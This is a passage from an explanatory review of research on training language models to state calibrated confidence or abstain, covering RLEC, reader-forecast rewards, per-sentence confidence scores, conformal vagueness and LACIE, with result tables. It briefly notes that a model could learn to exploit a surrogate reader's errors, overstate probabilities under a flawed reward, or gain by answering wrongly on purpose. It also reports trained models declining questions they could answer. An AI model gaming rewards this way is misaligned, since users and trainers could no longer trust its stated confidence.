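| six right, two wrong | 9 | 2.50 and −7.50 | 0.58 and −1.73 |
| six abstentions, two wrong | 1 | 0.25 and −0.75 | 0.58 and −1.73 |
| six abstentions, two wrong | 9 | 2.25 and −6.75 | 0.58 and −1.73 |

The same thing happens in any group with only two distinct rewards, because the division removes the size of the gap between them and leaves only the proportions of the two outcomes.

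The lower half of the table shows why this matters for abstention. When a model abstains on some attempts and is wrong on others, a penalty of 9 should push it towards abstaining nine times as hard as a penalty of 1. When it abstains on some attempts and is right on the others, training pushes it towards answering, and the gap between the two rewards is 1 at every penalty. The model learns its threshold from the balance between these pushes, which no longer depends directly on the penalty after the division.

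Groups with all three outcomes keep some information about the penalty. Suppose a group has four right answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers. Two thirds of the answers given are right, which is good enough for a threshold of 0.5 but not for 0.9. The advantage of abstaining is −0.30 at a penalty of 1, so training discourages it, and +0.42 at a penalty of 9, so training encourages it. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Groups whose responses all earned the same reward, which provide no training signal, eventually dominated. Doubling the group size to 16 roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses and still did not make the model follow the target.

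### Keeping the penalty visible

RLEC, the fix that He and colleagues propose, starts by leaving out the division. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's average, as in the third column of the table, so a harsher penalty has a stronger effect.

This creates a new difficulty. Because the penalty has no upper limit, questions with targets near 1 can dominate the updates and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where t is the target and b is a number that the trainer chooses. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it becomes

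(1 − t)^(b − 1) · (p − t).

The first factor is always positive, so answering is still better than abstaining exactly when p is above t. Changing b affects only the strength of the training signal. At a target of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 when b is 0 and 0.9 when b is 1.

The factor (1 − t)^b plays the same role as the weights on users in the previous section. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives BAS when b = 0 and half the RLCR reward when b = 1.

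No fixed value of b worked well throughout training. With b at 0, the model soon learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b at 1, training was steady, but the model barely distinguished the targets. With b at 0.5, the distinction appeared only after about 400 of the roughly 590 training steps. RLEC raises b linearly from 0 to 1 during training so that the model learns the distinction early and training then becomes steadier.

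When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation in RLEC, the abstention rates for different targets were again nearly the same, which is good evidence for their diagnosis. The failure with b fixed at 1 shows that removing the division is not sufficient, and that the penalties must also stay large enough early on.

### Did the model follow the target?

He and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems. The other half came from a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, in which the relevant passages are sometimes missing. Each question had a confidence target. For one question in ten the target was 0, so the model should always answer, and for the rest it was drawn evenly between 0 and 0.9. They prompted the model to give a final answer only if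 its confidence was at least the target, and otherwise to write "I am not sure."

Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions on which the 4-billion-parameter model abstained from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, TruthRL's reward or an ordinary right-or-wrong reward hardly changed their behavior with the target. RLEC also lost little accuracy by learning to abstain. When told always to answer, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for the model with ordinary training.

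But a user who asked for answers that are right 90% of the time got answers that were right only 81% of the time. At a penalty of 9, these answers would lose her about 0.9 points each on average, so she would have done better without them.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. The next table gives the average shortfall, in percentage points, over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Targets that the model met count as zero, and a model that was never right would have a shortfall of 45.

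| Benchmark | 4B, ordinary training | 4B, RLEC | 30B, ordinary training | 30B, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 25.8 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (supplied passages) | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
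| GPQA (advanced science) | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short facts) | 38.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

The zeros for GSM8K are weak evidence, because models that are right more than 90% of the time meet every target without abstaining. The AIME result is the most impressive, because the larger model met every target even though it solved only 27% of the problems when made to answer. In a finer test on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with targets 0.01 apart, abstention rose steadily with the target. At low targets the model mostly dropped wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. The pattern continued up to 0.95, which is higher than any target used in training.

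On short facts, RLEC hardly reduced the shortfall. It made the larger model abstain more, which cut the losses users would suffer from wrong answers, but most of the answers it still gave were wrong. The training questions may partly explain this, because a model can check its working on a mathematics problem or notice that a passage is missing, but it has less evidence for judging whether it has recalled an obscure date correctly. This is the most important result for the technician, whose questions resemble SimpleQA more than AIME.

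Pooled over all the benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter model fell short by an average of 0.1 points and the smaller one by 1.3. Most of the pooled questions come from benchmarks where the larger model does well. If each benchmark counts equally, the larger model falls short by 8.3 points and the smaller one by 11.4. He and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

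They also measured what users would gain, scoring a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, and averaging over the ten targets. The smaller model scored 0.167 with ordinary training and 0.214 with RLEC. The version with b fixed at 1, which hardly distinguished the targets, scored 0.198. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from learning to abstain at all, and the remaining third from following the user's target.

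RLCR can serve the same users if a simple rule withholds any answer whose stated probability is below the target. With the smaller model, the benefit to users under this rule was 0.235, higher than with RLEC. With the larger model, RLEC led by 0.261 to 0.236, mainly because it abstained more on the two knowledge benchmarks. When the larger RLEC and RLCR models answered the same share of questions, they made about the same number of errors, so RLEC was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its advantage was that users could make it more cautious.

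### A choice without a probability

RLEC suits a technician who knows her error cost. She enters it as a number, such as 0.8, and the model returns either the name of a part or "I am not sure", so she doesn't have to interpret a percentage or apply a separate rule.

But she learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below 0.8. If the supplier starts accepting returns and her threshold falls to 0.6, she has to ask again. She also can't properly combine the answer with her own evidence, such as a worn label that seems to show the same part number, because she doesn't know how much weight the model's answer deserves.

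She could try to recover the probability by asking the same question at different targets and finding the target at which the model stops answering. Halving the range each time would locate it to within 0.01 in seven questions. This works only if the model has one stable level of confidence in one answer. He and colleagues avoid assuming this when they summarize RLEC's abstentions across targets, and the model may well name different parts on different attempts.

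Meeting the target on average does not guarantee good decisions either. Suppose the target is 0.8 and the model names equal numbers of common parts, which it gets right 99% of the time, and rare parts, which it gets right 65% of the time. Its accuracy is 82%, so it would pass a test of average accuracy. But the technician gains almost a day on average from each common part it names and loses three quarters of a day from each rare one, so the model should have declined to name the rare parts.

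Many users can't state an error cost. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely put a confidence threshold in a real prompt, and that tests without one can usefully measure whether a model can judge from context how serious an error would be. If a model needs a number and the user gives none, a default chosen by the developer brings back the single attitude to risk that explicit targets were meant to replace.

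A choice between answering and abstaining also leaves out many helpful partial answers, such as "sometime in autumn" from someone unsure of a birthday. Kalai and colleagues allow for these in principle, since their ideal is the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident, but RLEC's training allows only a final answer or an abstention. Long answers fit the scheme worst. Kalai and colleagues note that the simplest way to include them is to count any response containing a falsehood as an error. A biography with forty correct facts and one wrong date would then count as an error, and a model that abstained to avoid the penalty would withhold all forty correct facts.

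## How can long answers be trained through the forecasts their readers make?

A biography with forty correct facts and one wrong date is neither right nor wrong as a whole, so it has no single confidence that a trainer could score. But a reader may use it to answer a question that does have a right answer, such as where the subject was born. Band and colleagues base their training method on such questions. A reader reads the model's text and then gives a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The more probability the reader gives the right answer, the higher the model's reward.

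### Scoring the reader's forecast

In their notation, a user gives the model an open-ended request q, and the model writes a text z. Later the user faces a question x, whose right answer is y. The reader is a function f that turns the question and the text into a forecast f(x, z), with a probability for every possible answer. The probability of the right answer is written f(x, z)_y, and the reward is

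log f(x, z)_y.

Suppose the technician asks for a page about a pump and later needs to know which seal the pump takes. After reading the page, she gives seal A a 70% chance and seal B a 30% chance. The model's reward is ln 0.7, or −0.36, if A is right and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if B is right. If the pump takes seal C, which the page never mentioned, the penalty is unlimited.

This is the log score with more than two outcomes. If the model believes that each answer y has probability b_y, its expected reward is

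Σ b_y · log f(x, z)_y,

which is highest when the reader's forecast equals the model's belief. The model does best by writing a text that leaves the reader exactly as sure as the model is. Knowing more also pays, because the reward reaches its maximum of zero only when the reader is certain of the right answer.

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated after reading the model's texts. In the weakest version of the definition, only the reader's top answer counts:

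Pr(top answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1.

The strongest version requires the same of the reader's whole list of probabilities. The work on decision calibration shows that the weak version is enough for someone like the technician, who either acts on the top answer or declines and takes a fixed loss. Under either version, the text can use a hedge or a list of candidates instead of a number, as long as it leads the reader to the right forecast.

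Training on real losses is difficult partly because users' decisions are hard to trace back to a text. It would also have required a realistic sample of the requests people make and the questions they later face. Such a sample is hard to collect, so Band and colleagues used quiz questions instead.

### One question through the whole procedure

One test question was about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. The answer is *Treasure Island*. The paragraph quoted at the last step is the trained model's real output, but the values before it are invented to show how training would work on such a question.

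1. **Turn the question into a request.** The questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 2, turned each into an open-ended request, in this case for a paragraph about the book with the boy in the apple barrel.
2. **Sample and summarise.** The model in training, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, writes eight paragraphs. Suppose six name *Treasure Island*, one *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and one *Tom Sawyer*. Claude merges them into one paragraph that gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, and it treats the other claims in the same way, according to how many of the eight contain them.
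3. **Fine-tune on the summaries.** Band and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 requests paired with such summaries. The model learned to write in one attempt what had previously taken eight attempts and a summariser. Because the percentages come from its own samples, they start out close to its internal confidence.
4. **Train a surrogate reader.** Claude reads the fine-tuned model's paragraphs and makes forecasts from them. Calling Claude throughout reinforcement learning would be too expensive, so two smaller models learn to imitate it. The first lists the answers that a paragraph offers, here the three books. The second gives each a probability, and any answer not on the list gets zero.
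5. **Reinforce.** The model writes new paragraphs, the surrogate reads them, and training makes the paragraphs that earn more reward likelier.

The last step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). A separate network predicts the expected reward, and PPO makes a paragraph more likely if its reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. PPO also limits how much one update can change the model. GRPO replaces the predicted reward with the average reward of a group of paragraphs sampled for the same prompt.

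After 1,500 PPO steps, the model's paragraph gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and "another book" 5%. If a reader adopts these probabilities, the reward is ln 0.75, or −0.29. A paragraph that named the wrong book with certainty would receive a reward of minus infinity, so Band and colleagues treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which limits the penalty to −9.21.

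Band and colleagues also add two penalties. The first is necessary because the surrogate estimates each answer's probability separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Without it, a paragraph could get the full reward by making the surrogate assign 100% probability to every book it listed. The penalty is five times the gap between the sum and 1, so a paragraph with two books at 100% each would lose 5 points. They prove that any multiplier above 1 keeps the reward strictly proper. Inflating all the probabilities by a factor Z adds ln Z to the reward but subtracts more than Z − 1, which is always at least ln Z.

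The second penalty grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. If the trained model is a thousand times as likely as the starting model to write a given paragraph, it loses 0.69 points, as much as if the reader's probability for the right answer had halved. The surrogate was trained on the starting model's paragraphs, so it may misinterpret unfamiliar ones, and a model could learn to exploit those errors.

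The reward gives the model no credit for setting aside 5% for "another book". If the answer is a book that the paragraph doesn't name, the model gets the minimum score either way, so it would do better to spread the 5% over the named books and state 79%, 16% and 5%. The effect is larger on hard questions. A model that gives each of two candidates a 30% chance, and leaves 40% for answers it can't name, would maximize its reward by stating 50% for each candidate. The proof assumes that a text can assign a probability to every possible answer, which rules this problem out. Band and colleagues don't test how much overconfidence it causes in practice.

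### Results on questions and biographies

The main comparison is with a version of Llama that Band and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to include the right answer, with no statements of confidence. They tested all the models on new TriviaQA questions, questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, school and college science questions (SciQ) and biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ). They also asked for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim separately. Claude was the reader throughout. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

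| Test | Trained for factuality | Fine-tuned on summaries | Then trained on readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

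The gap between the first and last columns is less impressive than it looks, because any sensible hedging would lower the ECE in the first. Band and colleagues set confidence to 1 for a model that never expresses doubt, since a literal reader would be certain of everything it says, so its ECE is one minus its accuracy. Comparing the second and third columns is a fairer test of the reader-based reward. On TriviaQA, the reward cut the remaining ECE by about a third and raised accuracy by nearly four points, so the better calibration did not come from a loss of accuracy.

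A model could also get a low ECE by stating the same confidence every time, as model A does. Band and colleagues checked for this by plotting accuracy against confidence. The trained model used a wide range of confidences, and accuracy rose with confidence.

Calibration was worse on material further from trivia. If the calibration error on BioASQ is all overconfidence, readers were on average about 73% sure of answers that were right 39% of the time. A technician who acted on the confident answers could lose a great deal.

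Band and colleagues also print two randomly chosen examples from each question set. Six of the eight paragraphs state a clear degree of confidence in the right answer. The table shows the reward each paragraph would get, before the two penalties, if a reader took its stated confidence literally.

| Right answer | Factuality-trained model | Its score | Reader-trained model's confidence in the right answer | Its score |
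|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Treasure Island* | right | 0 | 75% | −0.29 |
| Metalloids | right | 0 | 70% | −0.36 |
| The HEXA gene | right | 0 | 70% | −0.36 |
| Jupiter | right | 0 | "certain" | 0 |
| A gun silencer | wrong | −9.21 | 25% | −1.39 |
| Rag GTPases (a group of enzymes) | wrong | −9.21 | 10% | −2.30 |

The reader-trained model's top answer is wrong on the same two questions, so the two models are equally accurate here. But its average score is −0.78, compared with −3.07 for the other model, because its responses showed when the top answer was likely to be wrong and still mentioned the right one. Its lists are not always sensible. On the silencer question, it gave "the Maxim gun" 50% and "the machine gun" 25% as separate answers, although the Maxim gun is a machine gun.

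Llama 2, Claude 2 and the version of GPT-4 used for comparison all date from 2023, so the absolute figures are out of date. Even then, prompting was an alternative to training. When its prompt included eight examples of summaries with confidence statements, GPT-4 was right on 80.4% of TriviaQA questions and had an ECE of 0.119. It was almost as well calibrated as the trained Llama and far more accurate.

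### Most of the paragraph goes unscored

During training, each paragraph is tested on a single question, and the request for the paragraph is a rewording of it. The model therefore has the reader's question before it writes. The rest of the paragraph, including its claim that the boy is called Jim Hawkins, doesn't affect the log score. Real readers, however, have questions that the writer did not expect.

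The biographies test this because a checker examines every claim. Training on readers' forecasts lowered ECE on the biographies only from 0.301 to 0.266, a proportionally smaller gain than on trivia. Most of the improvement over the factuality-trained model came earlier, from fine-tuning on summaries in which Claude had attached a confidence to many claims in each paragraph.

Fine-tuning also made the biographies more accurate, but Band and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger share of claims that are true but imprecise, so it helps readers less than the accuracy figures would imply. The sample outputs fit this explanation. A typical paragraph gives several hedged details, then ends with a confident but vague claim, such as one about the subject's lasting influence on the field. Vagueness would lower the model's reward only in the answer to the reader's question, where a text that names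 no candidate leaves the right answer with no probability.

### What the human readers did

Band and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with human readers. They gave a sample task to 117 crowdworkers, kept the 32 who read it as expected, and chose the 15 who did best on an hour-long test. These workers rated paragraphs by three models on 1,008 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
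| Trained for factuality | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Then trained on readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

These figures closely match those from Claude, so the model had not just learned to suit its surrogate reader. The first row supports the decision to count unhedged text as fully confident, because the ECE is again one minus the accuracy. The evidence for the last step of training is weaker than with Claude, because the 95% intervals for the two lower ECEs overlap slightly.

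But the workers' task differed considerably from ordinary reading. They saw the right answer beside the paragraph and reported how confident the text was in its top answer and whether that answer was correct. Band and colleagues told them to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew, and illustrated this with explicit percentages. Most of the statements about the answer were percentages too, so the workers were mostly copying a number out of the text, and their results show that people can do that. A technician reading about a pump would bring her own experience and might trust a long, detailed page more than its percentages justify, as Steyvers and colleagues found people did with longer explanations.

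The selection of workers also favoured agreement with Claude. Five of the 15 agreed with Claude much less after the qualifying test than during it, and Band and colleagues removed their ratings. The remaining workers' confidence ratings for the reader-trained model still had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's. The correlation between two workers was 0.89, though this comes from about 50 questions. Two readers can have similar ECEs while disagreeing about many individual paragraphs.

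Band and colleagues treat the reader's ECE as a proxy for decision quality. This is reasonable in theory for users who act on their forecasts, but nobody in the study made a decision, such as ordering a part or choosing a treatment.

### Calibrated for whom?

A text is calibrated only relative to a reader, and the choice of reader matters most when the model hedges in words. To score the biographies, Claude converted hedges into probabilities using a table from a study of how people understand hedging words. In that table "likely" means 75%, which is the bottom of the range for "likely" in Chaudhry and colleagues' table.

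Suppose the claims that a model calls "likely" are right 75% of the time. The model is calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 75%, but overconfident by ten points for a technician who takes it to mean 85%. She orders every part that the model calls likely and loses an average of a quarter of a day on each. A developer could train the model with her as the reader, and it would learn to use "likely" only for claims that are right 85% of the time, but that would make it underconfident for the first reader. Band and colleagues suggest tailoring the model's wording to particular groups of users.

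More realistic simulated readers might help. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) evaluates science news by what readers learn from it. Its simulated readers answer questions from background knowledge, read the article, write a short memory of it, and then answer again from that memory alone. The developers derived five types of reader from the behaviour of human participants. Unlike the literal reader, which has the text in front of it, these readers already know some things and forget others. But the measure of learning counts "I don't know" as incorrect, so an article gets no credit for moving someone from a false belief to justified doubt. A simulated reader used to train calibrated text would need to have a realistic memory and also answer with probabilities.

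### Scoring every sentence directly

When a text states a percentage and the reader simply copies it, the reader-based reward reduces to the log score of the stated number. A trainer could then leave out the reader and score the numbers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, do this for long answers. Their model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and a fact-checking model with access to search results or Wikipedia pages rates how factual the sentence is. With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a sentence with factuality f and stated confidence c earns a reward based on

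f · log c + (1 − f) · log(1 − c).

Their code then raises the size of the reward to the power of 1.5. This means the reward is no longer exactly proper, but the distortion is small. A model that believes a sentence has a 70% chance of being true does best by stating about 72%, which still rounds to 7 out of 10.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters using GRPO with this reward and, separately, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model pairs of texts and makes the better one more likely. The two texts in each pair had identical sentences, but one carried the fact-checked scores and the other random scores. The training requests asked about people, places and things that had come up in real chatbot conversations. The table gives results for held-out requests of this kind and for biographies. All methods rated fixed texts. Rank correlation is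 1 if confidence and factuality rank the sentences in the same order, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Method | ECE, chatbot topics | Rank correlation | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ (agreement among repeated samples) | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
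| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The first row is a real example of model A's problem. The prompted model had a low ECE on chatbot topics, but its numbers barely distinguished true sentences from false ones. Reinforcement learning improved both. Its advantage over LUQ was mostly in the scale of the numbers, since LUQ ordered the sentences about as well. The trained model was also 20 times faster than LUQ, which needs many samples for each answer.

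These figures don't show whether scoring sentences works better than scoring readers' forecasts. Zhang and colleagues left Band and colleagues' method out of their comparison because hedges within the prose are hard to compare automatically, and the two teams used different base models, fact-checkers and units of text. Scoring sentences covers the whole answer but requires evidence for every sentence, while scoring a reader's forecast requires only one question with a known answer.

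The sentence score can be ambiguous too. If a sentence contains several facts and one is wrong, the checker may rate it 7 out of 10, and the model learns to write 7. The technician can't tell whether the part number in that sentence has a 70% chance of being right or is the sentence's one false detail. The reward also doesn't depend on what she believes after reading, so it can't correct a confident tone that leads her to ignore the score.

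### Saying less instead of hedging

A writer who isn't sure that something happened in May 1994 can write "in the 1990s" instead. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) turn this into a procedure in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. The model answers a question 100 times. A second model groups the answers by meaning, starts a set with the most common group, and adds the groups closest to it until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. It then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set but not the rest. If the samples date Brexit to 2020, 2019 and 2016, a set that starts with 2020 adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common than 2019, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together.

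The share of samples to cover determines how vague the claims are. Jiang and colleagues choose this share using questions with known answers. A statistical test keeps only shares for which the error rate is very likely to stay below a chosen limit. On new questions from SimpleQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. Simply asking Llama 3 to be less specific worked less well because the model tended to replace every name with "someone" or "something".

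They report that a small model using this method was more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. The comparison is uneven because the small model could give vaguer answers, the grader did not penalize vagueness, and GPT-4o itself wrote the vaguer claims. The guarantee covers only the average over questions like those used to set the limit, so an individual claim may not have the promised chance of being true.

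Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 to rewrite claims directly at a requested level of confidence. The fine-tuned model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. For a man born on "May 8, 1994", it kept the full date at the lowest level and only the year at the next. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate", which tells the reader almost nothing.

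How much is lost by making a claim less specific depends on the reader's question. "Born in 1994" is enough for someone who wants to know the man's age to within a year, and they don't have to interpret a percentage. But the technician can't order "a rubber seal of a common size", however certain the claim is. If she knew there was a 75% chance that it was a particular seal, she would at least know what to check first.

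## What happens when a model is rewarded for being believed only when it is right?

Band and colleagues' reader turns a text into probabilities. People who can't check an answer often make a cruder judgement, accepting or rejecting it based on how confident it sounds. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model on that judgement. A speaker model answers a question, a listener model accepts or rejects the answer based on how confident it sounds, and training favours answers that the listener accepts when they are right and rejects when they are wrong. The speaker doesn't have to state a number, so it can also learn to convey confidence through hedges, tone and detail.

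### Building the training pairs

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues sampled ten responses from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The prompt asked for one or two sentences that reflected how confident the model was and why. Each response then went through four steps.

1. **Check the answer.** The model extracts the short answer from the response, and a program compares it with the accepted answers.
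2. **Mask it.** The program replaces the answer with a placeholder, so that "I'm sure it was Milton" becomes "I'm sure it was ___".
3. **Ask the listener.** Mistral 7B, now as the listener, reads the masked response. Its prompt tells it to pretend it knows nothing about the world and to accept the response only if it sounds confident. The probability it assigns to "yes" is its acceptance probability.
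4. **Apply a cut-off.** Responses with an acceptance probability above 0.66 count as accepted.

The masking is necessary because, without it, the listener relied on its own knowledge despite being instructed not to. When the speaker and listener were the same model, the listener accepted most responses.

The cut-off of 0.66 is the median acceptance probability in the training data, so about half the responses count as accepted no matter how many are right. An accepted response sounds more confident than Mistral's typical response, but doesn't necessarily have a 66% chance of being right.

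Each response now has one of four outcomes, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rank. The values in the last column are illustrative and are not used in training.

| Outcome | Rank | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| right and accepted | joint first | 1 |
| wrong and rejected | joint first | 1 |
| right but rejected | third | 0.5 |
| wrong but accepted | last | 0 |

Two responses to the same question form a training pair if their ranks differ. Suppose the technician's question gets a wrong response, "It's definitely seal A", and a right one, "Maybe seal B, but I'm guessing". The listener accepts the first and rejects the second, so the second is preferred, although a confident "seal B" would rank higher still. The ranking allows five kinds of pair, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept 2,757 of each, or 13,785 in all.

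### A ranking without a threshold

The training method is DPO, one of the two that Zhang and colleagues used. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to a response y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gave it. For a pair with preferred response y⁺ and other response y⁻, DPO computes the margin

m = β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

and minimizes the loss −ln(1/(1 + e^(−m))). At the start both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.14 and a loss of 0.63. As the margin grows, the pair has less effect on the model. PPO and GRPO need new responses and a numerical reward for each, whereas DPO needs only a fixed set of pairs and the winner of each. The loss doesn't depend on how much better the winner is.

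That omission matters because the size of the differences determines when a model should sound confident. Take the illustrative values and an answer with probability p of being right. If the listener accepts it, its expected value is p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p. If the listener rejects it, the expected value is p · 0.5 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − 0.5p. Acceptance is better when p > 1 − 0.5p, which means when p is above two thirds. (The resemblance to the cut-off of 0.66 is a coincidence.)

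Other values fit the same ranking. If a right but rejected answer has value v, accepting has the higher expected value when p is above 1/(2 − v). The ranking requires only that v lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The technician's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a v of 0.75, but DPO would receive the same pairs from someone with a threshold of 0.55.

The mix of pairs determines whether training favors confident or hedged responses. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to some kind of question are right, the model can't tell which, and a trainer pairs a confident response with a hedged one. The confident response wins if both are right, which has probability p². The hedged response wins whenever the confident one is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. If only the confident one is right, the two tie and form no pair. The confident response therefore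 wins more often when p² is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above about 0.62. LACIE keeps equal numbers of all five kinds of pair, which changes these proportions and makes the threshold in its training hard to work out. One of the five kinds ranks a hesitant wrong answer above a hesitant right one, which affects whether a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

### Results with a model as listener

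Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested three speakers on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, with Mistral 7B as the listener for all three. The main baseline is the same models trained with DPO on correctness alone, which prefers right answers to wrong ones regardless of how they sound. In the table, AUROC and ECE use the listener's acceptance probability as the confidence. The ECE weights every bin equally and excludes abstentions. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right.

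| Speaker | Training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 1% |
| | correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 0.57 | 0.19 | 55% | 13% |
| | correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 63% | 10% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 70% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 13% |
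| | correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 12% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 33% |

Before training, the listener could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by their tone. LACIE improved this far more than training on correctness did. If the technician's questions were like these, only the largest model with LACIE would save her time, an average of 0.2 days per accepted answer. With Mistral she would still lose about half a day per order.

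The advantage is less consistent for models already trained for chat. On the chat version of Llama 3 8B, LACIE and correctness-only training gave almost the same AUROC (0.72 and 0.71), ECE (0.12 and 0.11) and precision (70% for both). LACIE's remaining benefit was that the listener accepted 83% of the right answers, up from 56%.

Every training response contained an answer, so the abstentions are a side effect of the training. The trained models abstained mostly on hard questions. The original Mistral was right on 33% of the questions that the LACIE version declined and on 62% of those that the LACIE version answered. The gap was narrower for the largest model, 47% against 64%, so its LACIE version declined many questions that the original would have got right. One question asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The original Mistral correctly named "Upside Down",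 while the LACIE version replied that it was not familiar with her work.

These abstentions lower the number of right answers. The largest model was right on 46% of all questions after LACIE and on 68% after correctness-only training. Even among the questions each version answered, the LACIE version was less accurate, at 69% compared with 78%. A user who can easily check answers might prefer the second model, even though its tone is less informative.

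The training also carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Judge models rated 27% of the original Mistral's answers truthful, compared with 39% after correctness-only training and 55% after LACIE. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90% with LACIE, since "I don't know" is truthful but not informative. Such answers explain only part of the gain in truthfulness. Even if every uninformative answer counted as truthful, 45% of the LACIE model's answers would still be both truthful and informative, compared with at most 27% of the original model's.

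### Results with people as listeners

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked five crowdworkers to accept or reject answers in a trivia game, where the model appeared as a teammate. They chose 100 questions, half of which the original Mistral had answered correctly, and had the workers judge answers from both the original and the LACIE version. They left out questions whose answers the workers knew. The last row of the table follows from the other counts by subtraction.

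| Outcome | Original Mistral (79 answers) | With LACIE (78 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| right and accepted | 31 | 30 |
| right but rejected | 6 | 7 |
| wrong but accepted | 32 | 17 |
| wrong and rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted about three quarters of the original model's wrong answers but only about two fifths of the trained model's. They accepted right answers about as often from both. Both models were right 37 times, so the improvement came from how the trained model expressed itself. If the technician had acted on every accepted answer, she would have lost 97 days with the original model and 38 with the trained one. She would still have done better with the manual than with the trained model, because only 64% of its accepted answers were right.

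The drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant, but five people are too few to show how readers generally respond. The selection also favoured people who go by tone, because workers qualified by accepting or rejecting four sample answers as expected, two confident and two plainly unsure. Their instructions said that a wrong acceptance was worse than a wrong rejection. They also told workers to reject any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, although the scoring printed beside this advice made acceptance worthwhile only above 57%. Workers' pay didn't depend on their score, so accepting a wrong answer didn't reduce it.

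The speaker models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the human test used the smallest of them. Newer models may hedge differently without special training.

### Only two tones to learn

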